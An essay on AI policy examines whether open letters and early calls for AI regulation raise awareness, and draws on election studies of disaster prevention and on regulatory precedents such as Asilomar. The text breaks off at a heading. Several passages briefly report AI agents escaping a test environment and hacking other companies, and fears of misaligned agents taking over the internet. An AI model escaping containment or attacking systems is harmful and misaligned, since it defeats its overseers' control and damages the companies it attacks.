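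Some writers on AI risk in the early 2010s had put more hope in an "AGI Sputnik". They thought regulation might need a technical achievement so striking that the public and politicians could no longer doubt that human-level AI was possible. But they recognized that human-level AI might follow soon afterwards, while arms-control treaties take far longer to negotiate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, similarly argued in 2026 that without groundwork, governments and companies trying to slow AI development will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

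### How few people had thought about it

The campaigners were right that few people had considered the risk by the time ChatGPT came out. In December 2022 the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Only 7% mentioned AI, robots or computers (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, where "xrisk" means existential risk). More people pick AI when they see it on a list. In YouGov polling from 2023, cited by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024), respondents chose up to three likely causes of extinction. About 17% chose AI, 55% nuclear war and 38% climate change.

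But people can support regulation without having thought about extinction. *Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, shows US support for a government-mandated pause rising from 56% to 66% in the Observatory's surveys, while no more than 15% named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction. Most supporters can't have readily thought of AI as an extinction risk.

So general calls aren't needed to win public support for regulation as such. They might make the issue more salient and change which danger people want rules for. In December 2025, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* still considered majority support unlikely for rules aimed specifically at extinction rather than, for example, job losses.

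### What a vague demand gathers

A short demand brings unlikely allies together. In October 2025, Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Trump's ally Steve Bannon and some of the founders of modern AI signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). It is hard to imagine them agreeing on the text of a bill.

Even specialists may sign the same statement for different reasons. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", requesting tools for slowing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported some of their reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely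 difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. The number of signatures on such a letter therefore overstates support for any particular rule.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes on AI politics, argued that a movement influences legislators by promising votes in return for a policy. If its supporters want something as vague as "AI regulation", he thinks, a legislator can earn those votes with a rule that does nothing about severe risks. For example, legislators might pass a law on labelling chatbots instead of the imaginary Model Containment Act and still get credit for regulating AI.

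Some people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence also welcome weak rules. Disclosure rules can reveal alarming behaviour, and they require much of the same monitoring that a strict rule would need. A weak law might also get politicians used to regulating AI, or it might make them less willing to regulate it further, since they could point to the law they already had. Psychologists have studied a related question, whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, with mixed results. Historically, only some weak laws have led to strong ones.

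Specific demands have a different weakness in that they go out of date. Leicht notes that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be making an unworkable demand today. General calls don't need rewriting every year, which seems to favour them, but Leicht argues that movements hold together around concrete demands and a visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so supporters have no agreed reason to change course when their leaders ask them to.

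Leicht therefore expects popular causes such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies to take over any mass movement on AI safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found many sceptics who shared this doubt, and little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity. Others accept that risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommended seeking common ground in unions, churches and town halls.

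These plans ask for much more than a signature. Because an open letter has no members, it avoids Leicht's worry that members could take over, but it also doesn't commit anyone to do anything after signing.

### Respectability and the Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can support without seeming extreme. Campaigners hope that a radical demand will shift the window, so that milder demands look moderate by comparison. But such a demand could also make everyone who worries about AI look extreme.

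Social scientists have studied both possibilities in protest movements as the "radical flank effect". Leicht reads this research as showing that vocal activists can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He doubts that AI safety meets this condition, because the same donors may fund the protesters and the policy experts, and opponents would quickly point that out. The comparison with AI letters is loose, because a radical flank usually consists of people who block roads, whereas the best-known signatories of the letters are scientists, executives and celebrities.

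In California, SB 1047 failed in 2024, and the milder SB 53 passed a year later. The stricter bill may have made SB 53 look reasonable, but it is at least as likely that SB 53 passed simply because it was weaker.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems at first to be a clear example of the Overton window moving. In January 2026, his *The Adolescence of Technology* complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024 and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. "It was clear even then that a backlash was inevitable," he wrote. Eight months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities.

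But Amodei didn't credit the earlier campaigners. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems in July. He still believes a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

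If Amodei is right, the people who made the idea of a pause familiar did so by calling for one that would have been useless, which complicates the awareness argument. They could reply that the mechanism for a pause takes years to prepare, so the calls have to start before a pause would be useful. Amodei's own plan depends on cooperation between governments, which no government had arranged by the time he wanted it.

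### Leicht's case against early alarms

ChatGPT's release opened a policy window for people worried about frontier models. Looking back on the next two years in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) thought they had tried to do too much with it. His essay is mainly about attempts to pass binding rules, but much of it also applies to the warnings that accompanied them.

Leicht's first objection is that early warnings can sound like false alarms. Policy organisations usually call a disaster possible rather than likely, but after a few hurried meetings and news stories, people remember the disaster and forget the qualification. His example is the use of AI to develop pathogens, which advocates used to make the danger concrete. Some decision-makers concluded that the threat was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that current systems added little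 to the biological risk, the advocates lost credibility.

A law about a future danger also brings paperwork and delays at once, while its benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, perhaps years later. Nobody's life gets noticeably better in the meantime, which makes such laws unpopular and easier to attack. Opponents who organise against one such law stay organised afterwards. Leicht observed that the critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it even after its sponsors made substantial concessions, and he expected them to be more effective the next time because they would know one another and which arguments worked.

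He would rather have used the early attention to support expert institutions. Governments had founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, with little resistance from industry. These institutes could build skill and credibility, and their recommendations would have influence at the next opportunity to regulate. Meanwhile, medium-sized harms would probably raise awareness without any campaign.

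One reply is that the institutes needed early attention too. Governments founded them after a year in which AI risk was constantly in the news, and open letters were part of that news. Leicht's essay is a good argument against using attention for restrictive bills, but it doesn't show that the same institutes would have appeared without that early attention.

Another reply is that the people who warned about pathogens were early, unlike the boy who cried wolf, who lied. By 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models had crossed a danger threshold, so anyone who had dismissed the first warning would have been wrong to dismiss the next. But this doesn't help the advocates if people have already stopped listening to them.

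The campaigners' example of the intensive care units is an argument against the idea that harm will raise awareness by itself, since people may not see what caused the harm. Leicht concedes that his view is less persuasive if AI's abilities jump, leaving no clear warning before the danger is great.

By late 2026, events had supported some of his expectations:

- **Harms and awareness.** In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 24% to 34% in under a year. The Observatory's tentative explanation was faster progress and a summer of misbehaving AI systems, with heavy media coverage.
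- **Legislation.** Leicht doubted that the early campaigns had done much for the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by, say, 2028. The laws that California and New York have since passed are mostly about transparency and don't refute him.
- **Opposition.** It did organise, and it won the presidential order of December 2025 against state AI laws. But opponents of regulation also lost. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht credits this to public feeling that legislators believed was genuine.
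- **Institutions.** These proved less secure than he had hoped. Besides revoking Biden's order on AI, the Trump administration gave the US AI Safety Institute a new name in 2025, without the word "safety". Leicht had warned that its link to Biden's order exposed it.

There is less sign that false alarms have done lasting damage. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), issued by the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI, described recent incidents as a "warning shot to us all". These lawmakers evidently hadn't tired of warnings, but they had believed the earlier ones, so they are a poor test of whether false alarms make politicians stop listening. Leicht's argument depends on the politicians who lost patience in 2024, and nobody seems to have followed up with them.

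### The calls from 2017 to 2025

In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that regulators should act before a disaster rather than after it. He proposed no particular rule. In 2025 California became the first state to enact a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. If the speech helped prepare anyone for that law, the effect took eight years to show.

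The pause letter of March 2023 made much more definite demands. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and, eventually, tens of thousands of others signed it. No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, attributes the letter to industry outsiders and notes that the leading companies' core staff did not take part.

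Two months later the Center for AI Safety got the heads of the leading AI companies to sign a statement by asking almost nothing of them. Its single sentence called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and did not mention regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed, along with many academics. That autumn Biden issued his order on AI safety and Britain held the first international summit on the subject. Both events are consistent with the idea that the statement had made the concern respectable, but by then officials had also had about a year to try ChatGPT for themselves.

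The CAIS statement is the only one of these calls with comparable surveys from shortly before and after it. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023, and two of its researchers, Elsey and Moss, repeated some of the questions in June. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that the share who did not worry at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives fell from 27% to 24%, while the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. In June, most adults still worried only a little or not at all.

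A three-point change is small for a spring in which the risk of extinction from AI made headlines. However, the poll question didn't match the statement well, because someone can think AI might end humanity without worrying about it day to day. The Center also cared whether experts knew one another's views, which a poll of the public can't measure.

The two calls of 2025 targeted particular dangers. In September more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should permit. They left the choice of red lines to governments. This call is unusually easy to judge because it set a deadline for an agreement.

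The October statement on superintelligence, again from the Future of Life Institute, had more than 700 signatories when it appeared. They wanted superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. This would be early regulation, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. In a poll the institute released with the statement, the public generally agreed with it, according to Nolan. But the poll was taken before the statement appeared, so it can't show whether the statement changed public opinion.

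### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter of 28 July, differed from the earlier ones in that its signatories worked for the companies that build frontier models. They included Amodei and several co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The list had 1,134 entries on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it.

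It is less clear who drafted the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it publicly as companies, so it was not a staff revolt.

The letter's signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The signatories wanted the tools ready before AI could do AI research by itself, which their employers believed might be close. They proposed no rule and did not specify what would trigger the tools' use.

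The signatory most relevant to the awareness argument is John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Each company fears that it would lose the race if it slowed down alone, so it helps to know that the others would also like to slow down. Support from engineers may also matter later, because a rule works badly when the people who must follow it think it is foolish.

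Common knowledge was limited even here. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 (almost a quarter) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). This suggests that the opinion wasn't yet entirely safe to hold publicly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition on the same day, Huxiu reported, although his chief scientist had signed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the same laboratories had championed openness only days before. Those goals may conflict, because slowing AI down is harder when anyone can download the models.

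Amodei's essay of September 2026 borrowed the letter's phrase, but it was a separate, personal appeal and went further. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-like access to work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting such evaluators, and he wanted governments to require its rivals to do the same. He feared that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so governments would have to act quickly to regulate before the danger arrived.

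Altman and Musk responded favourably. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the admission that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Respectable signatories can thus make a concern look more serious but the proposed remedy look more self-interested. Few people suspect outsiders, such as the Future of Life Institute, of protecting a market position, but the companies can ignore them.

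In November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation. The awareness argument predicts this sequence of a general letter in July, a plan in September and principles for a law in November, but the sequence doesn't show that the letter caused the plan or the principles.

### What timing cannot show

Axios listed events from shortly before the July letter. In April, Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model. In June, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The break-ins could explain both the letter and any increase in politicians' concern about AI risk in August.

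Most calls for regulation have this problem, because people write open letters when something has alarmed them. The Observatory's surveys show how hard it is to separate the causes.

| Period | Americans naming AI as an extinction risk | Calls in the period | Also in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 7% to 12% | Pause letter | ChatGPT's rapid spread; release of GPT-4 |
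| April 2023 to April 2024 | 12% to 15% | Extinction statement | Biden's order; first AI safety summit |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15% to 24% | Red-lines call; superintelligence statement | "Reasoning" models; fights over state laws |
| December 2025 to later in 2026 | 24% to 34% | "Pacing the Frontier" | Anthropic's hacking model; OpenAI's escaped agents |

Awareness rose in all four periods, each of which had at least one general call for regulation. It rose most slowly in the year of the extinction statement, and quickly when people could see AI doing something new. That fits the view that events raise awareness more than letters do, but four periods are far too few to settle the question.

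Each survey also had only 300 respondents, so chance alone could easily produce the rise from 12% to 15%. The Observatory would need about 2,000 people per survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. The later increases are too large to be due to chance, but the respondents came from an online panel, and the Observatory puts little weight on the exact level.

Better evidence would include an estimate of what would have happened without the call. Researchers could survey the same people just before and just after a call made in a quiet month, or compare two similar countries if newspapers covered the call heavily in one and ignored it in the other. They could also study letters that got little coverage because they came out on the day of an earthquake or a royal death. If awareness rises just as much after those letters as after letters that led the news, the letters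 probably aren't causing the rise.

An organiser could test the effect on legislators by sending a call to a random half of a state's legislators and comparing how many in each half later sponsor or vote for a bill. Randomised tests of wording can show whether reading an argument changes somebody's mind, but not whether a thousand signatures change what a legislator thinks it is safe to propose, which is the effect the organisers of these letters are counting on.

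## Election studies on whether voters reward prevention

Anyone deciding what is safe to propose has to consider the next election, where prevention can lose more votes than it wins. A mayor who raises a levee must defend the tax this year, but the flood that the levee holds back may come fifteen years later, under another mayor. When it does come, the town stays dry and few people think of the levee. A mayor who does nothing loses no support until the flood, and can then be seen handing out relief money. Political scientists call the resulting neglect of the future electoral short-termism.

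Voters may fail to reward prevention even if they aren't short-sighted. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but can't see politicians' motives. A governor who spends heavily on flood defences might be worried about floods, or might want to help friends in construction. In the outcome they describe, voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. An AI licensing law could raise similar suspicions, since voters can't easily tell whether its sponsors want to protect the public or to protect large AI companies from competition.

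### Disaster spending and presidential votes

The best-known evidence on how voters behave comes from US counties. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records for about 3,100 counties on votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal spending, and damage from natural disasters that cost at least $50,000. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused about $16.5 billion in damage a year, and the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

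Their statistical model explains the vote for the president's party in a county as follows:

vote share = a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The model measures damage and spending as the logarithm of dollars per person over the three years before the election. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings. The model therefore tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when spending there had been higher than usual.

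Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. Even at the top of the 95% margin of error, the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained the party only about 0.1 points.

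The relief figure may be somewhat too high, because presidents sent more relief to counties that had already supported them. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but they couldn't rule out every such bias. But voters elsewhere have also rewarded relief. According to PoliSciData's *Voter Gratitude Persists*, the German government's response to the Elbe floods of 2002 added 7 points to the incumbent party's vote in the affected areas.

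Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters didn't reward preparedness. Projects begun and finished within one term didn't win votes either, which suggests the problem wasn't that a later president got the credit. Spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years, though it should have mattered more if voters remembered only the last few months. Large projects won no more votes than small ones.

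The best-supported explanation was that voters like direct payments. Relief won votes when it went directly to recipients such as individuals and small businesses, but not when it funded collective purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending was also collective, so the study can't show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to recipients.

This detail matters for AI because a law passed after an AI disaster would provide a collective benefit, just as one passed before it would. If the pattern carries over, a politician would gain votes by compensating the victims, but not necessarily by regulating. The study is therefore weaker evidence that voters prefer reactive regulation to early regulation than its headline result suggests.

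Voters may also have rewarded one preparedness programme. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which brought in local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck Puget Sound, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

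### Where the $15 comes from

To find out what the country was losing, Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two four-year election cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with 0.105% less damage.

Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles came to $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million. Dividing the first result by the second gives $7.37 of damage avoided within a single cycle for each dollar spent.

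But flood defences last longer than four years. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the defences lose 6% of their effectiveness a year, and discounted future savings by 4% a year, so the savings in each four-year cycle are worth about two-thirds of those in the cycle before. Adding up the savings from all future cycles gives about $15, roughly double the first figure.

Many discussions of disaster policy have since cited that number, usually without its margin of error of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, so if officials chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar will prevent less damage. Even $3 would be a good return, though, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending another $1 per person on preparedness would have left the country about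 $4 billion better off.

### What people say they want

Voters who don't reward a president for preparedness may not want it, or may never have heard about it. In the three years before the 2000 election, preparedness spending was $1.59 per person, which would have been easy to miss. County election returns can't separate these two explanations, so later researchers asked people directly.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans in a survey to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as underinvestment because preparedness is much more cost-effective. But federal authorities had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so the median respondent wanted a far more even split than the government's.

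They also ran two experiments. In the first, they told a random third of respondents that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave preparedness about $5 million more than the control group, which gave it $44 million on average. In the second, respondents considered a dam that would save $20 million in a flood, on a river that floods once every ten years. The dam's price was randomly set at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. On a scale that ran up to 100, average support was 63 at the highest price and only about five points higher at the lowest. The effects were similar among Republicans and Democrats.

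Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenged the idea that voters are the obstacle to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should prioritise disaster prevention and 20% said it should prioritise relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Reading arguments for relief modestly reduced support for prioritising prevention, and reading arguments for prevention reduced support for relief by about as much.

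Their most relevant test asked people to judge a governor seeking re-election. Each respondent rated four versions, in which the governor had or had not increased spending on prevention, and had or had not increased it on relief. The descriptions said that any increase meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Increasing prevention spending brought 3.3 times as much electoral benefit as increasing relief spending. The prevention increase raised the share who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while the relief increase raised it by 1.5.

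This result is compatible with the county result, though the two seem to conflict. Every respondent in the experiment learned what the governor had done about disasters and little else. In a real election, the news covers relief but usually not prevention, and inflation, party loyalty and scandal compete for voters' attention. The experiment shows that prevention can win votes once voters know about it, but gives much less evidence of how much attention they would pay to it outside the experiment.

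The survey's wording may also have increased support for prevention. It described prevention as spending in advance "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending would work. Voters considering a real proposal have to decide whether it would work.

Gilens and colleagues also examined real votes. Among state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022, they found 11 that legislatures had referred to voters in general elections and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election measures referred by legislatures. That difference amounts to less than one measure, and some of the 11 followed a recent disaster. Still, the results show that voters will sometimes approve costly prevention when they vote on it separately, as Californians did in 2006 with a $4.1 billion bond for flood control.

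Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports Short's advice that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend on prevention. He says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project is bipartisan, and officials explain its purpose. Those conditions are hard for a new kind of law to meet. A reader of the blog post *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention* had raised a more basic doubt about whether people's answers to questions about hypothetical taxes show what they would do about real ones.

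### Whether living through a disaster changes minds

Bechtel and Mannino found no sign that flood victims support flood defences more than other people do. They measured exposure by asking people what had happened to their households over ten years, and separately by matching their home counties to records of damage and injuries. Neither measure predicted support for preparedness, but general patience did, with the most patient respondents giving preparedness about $2 million more of the $100 million.

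Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, in the Journal of Politics, describes a survey of more than 600,000 Germans before and after the 2021 floods, which found that direct exposure had a negligible effect on concern about the climate. But an average can hide opposite shifts among different groups. *Flooding the vote* used individual voting histories to study the same floods and found that exposure made people who had not previously voted Green four to five points more likely to do so, and made previous Green voters less likely to vote Green again.

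Concern after a disaster can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The comparison exaggerates the drop because the first question allowed two answers, and some residents may have worried less because repairs were under way. Malhotra nevertheless used it in a Good Authority article early in the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that politicians had neglected public health for years because voters would not have rewarded them for preparing.

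These findings suggest that a small AI disaster may not create lasting demand for strict rules. But the studies mostly concern dangers people already know about, such as floods, and people could learn something new from a first serious AI incident.

### What legislators believe about voters

If voters are willing to support prevention, politicians may be misjudging them. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a national survey experiment with the public and state legislators. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. After seeing what their state spent, respondents on average wanted about six times as much for both preparedness and relief, according to Gilens and colleagues. That figure is too large to take literally as a budget, but it suggests that respondents were not indifferent.

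The legislators were also open to spending more on preparedness. But they wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and they said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. Correcting their beliefs about public opinion might therefore not be enough. A legislator may know that voters favour a levee and still expect them to forget it by election day, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that expectation is reasonable.

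### From floods to AI

All these studies concern public spending on disasters, and none tests whether voters reward a politician for regulating a company. More direct evidence has to come from polls about AI and from elections such as the 2026 midterms. Some of the reasoning still applies to AI regulation, though. If the imaginary Model Containment Act worked, voters would again see no disaster, and the Act's opponents could say that the danger had never been real.

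The comparison works best for cyberattacks. They recur, victims can often count their losses, and defenders know many remedies, such as fixing flaws in software. A rule meant to keep AI-assisted attacks from becoming a disaster is therefore fairly similar to a flood defence. For loss of control, we have no series of past disasters from which to calculate a figure like $15, and experts disagree about which safeguards would work.

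That gap also affects persuasion. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that information about past losses could increase support for preparedness without predictions of future ones. Bechtel and Mannino also used a past loss, the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Supporters of a rule on loss of control over AI have only predictions to offer, and the public has less reason to trust those than the known cost of past damage.

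A levee needs taxes, whereas early AI rules mainly impose costs on companies, although customers may eventually bear some of the burden through higher prices or delayed products. Since a majority in Gilens and colleagues' surveys favoured prevention even after a reminder about taxes, rules that need little public money might be easier to sell to voters. But the cost of a rule on frontier models falls on a few rich companies with good reason to fight it, rather than on many taxpayers who each lose a little. Short-termism among voters may therefore matter less than pressure from those companies.

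### When politicians are in danger too

The essay *AI risk and the rational voter* argues that a danger to everyone gives each person little reason to act, because one person's effort hardly changes the outcome. It adds that a few leaders do have real influence, but they might accept the risk for what they could gain. The essay makes this argument against the view that disaster studies are a misleading guide to AI policy. People who hold that view point out that an AI catastrophe could kill legislators along with everyone else, whereas floods rarely threaten the people who set the flood budget, and conclude that politicians would surely act in time.

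Other shared dangers suggest that politicians' interest in their own survival isn't enough to ensure adequate prevention. Nuclear war and pandemics threaten politicians too, yet Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing more to prevent such catastrophes, including AI disasters. A total catastrophe also leaves no second chance to apply its lessons. In a 2008 comment on Econlib, David Balan guessed that prevention is politically rewarded after a disaster has made the danger vivid, and saw a problem when the threat is to the whole Earth.

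The more power politicians have over whether AI regulation passes, the more reason the danger to their own lives gives them to support it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator sees a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, that the Model Containment Act would halve it, and that her vote has a 1% chance of deciding whether the act passes. Voting for it lowers her own risk of death by one in 20,000. If that vote also adds one percentage point to her chance of losing her seat, self-interest favours the act only if she values her life at more than 200 times her seat. For a president facing the same risks, whose signature decides the matter, the ratio is only two. Fear for their own lives is therefore a much stronger reason to expect early action from heads of government than from legislators, provided they believe the danger is real.

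## Technologies regulated before and after a disaster

Governments have occasionally regulated a technology before it hurt anyone, but more often they have waited until after it did. The six rules in the table include examples of both, and one borderline case, the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed after ozone loss had begun but before most of the harm to people had.

| Rule | What people knew | Who bore the cost | What prompted action | Time taken | Did it last? |
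|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA (genes joined from different species), 1976 | Possible hazards, almost no data | Researchers | A warning from the researchers themselves | 3 years | Relaxed by about 1982 |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | How lasers injure eyes | A few armies and arms makers | A campaign, and weapons about to go on sale | 9 years | Still in force |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | A theory from 1974, a measured hole from 1985 | Chemical companies | The hole | 13 years | Still in force |
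| US drug safety law, 1938 | Deaths, and an obsolete older law | Drug companies | A poisonous medicine | 5 years | Still in force |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Thousands of birth defects abroad | Drug companies | Thalidomide | 3 years | Still in force |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Millions of deaths, disputed origin | Governments | COVID-19 | Over 3 years | Too recent to judge |

The times for the top three rules are counted from the first organised warning, and the rest from the first bill, hearing or decision to negotiate, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, two of the three rules that came early or fairly early took about a decade, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to regulate AI within a few years.

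### Gene splicing

In 1973, biologists at a conference raised concerns about a new technique for joining DNA from different species. They feared it could turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics, made a toxin or caused cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to join a voluntary moratorium on some of these experiments. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone complied, although many thought the fears unfounded. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, issued guidelines based on those rules in June 1976.

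At an earlier meeting, Francis Black of Yale objected that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, came to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA weren't a law, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation, and lost grants as a result. The rules were optional for industry, which was small at that point and had no such grants to lose. Companies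 submitted their plans voluntarily.

None of the feared hazards appeared, and NIH had dropped most of the rules by about 1982. In the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. Walters thinks the guidelines' main fault was that they lacked a clear process for revision, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions hampered the experiments that would have shown how large the risks were. This supports the distinction Casper and colleagues draw for AI, since a limit on research can delay the evidence that a reporting duty would speed up.

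Without the NIH guidelines, scientists might have faced harsher restrictions. On the day NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Members of Congress were considering a new regulatory agency. Berg and Singer believe that scientists avoided restrictive national laws by being open about the risks. The Center for Genetics and Society carries a less admiring account, in which Asilomar's lasting legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves.

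### Blinding lasers

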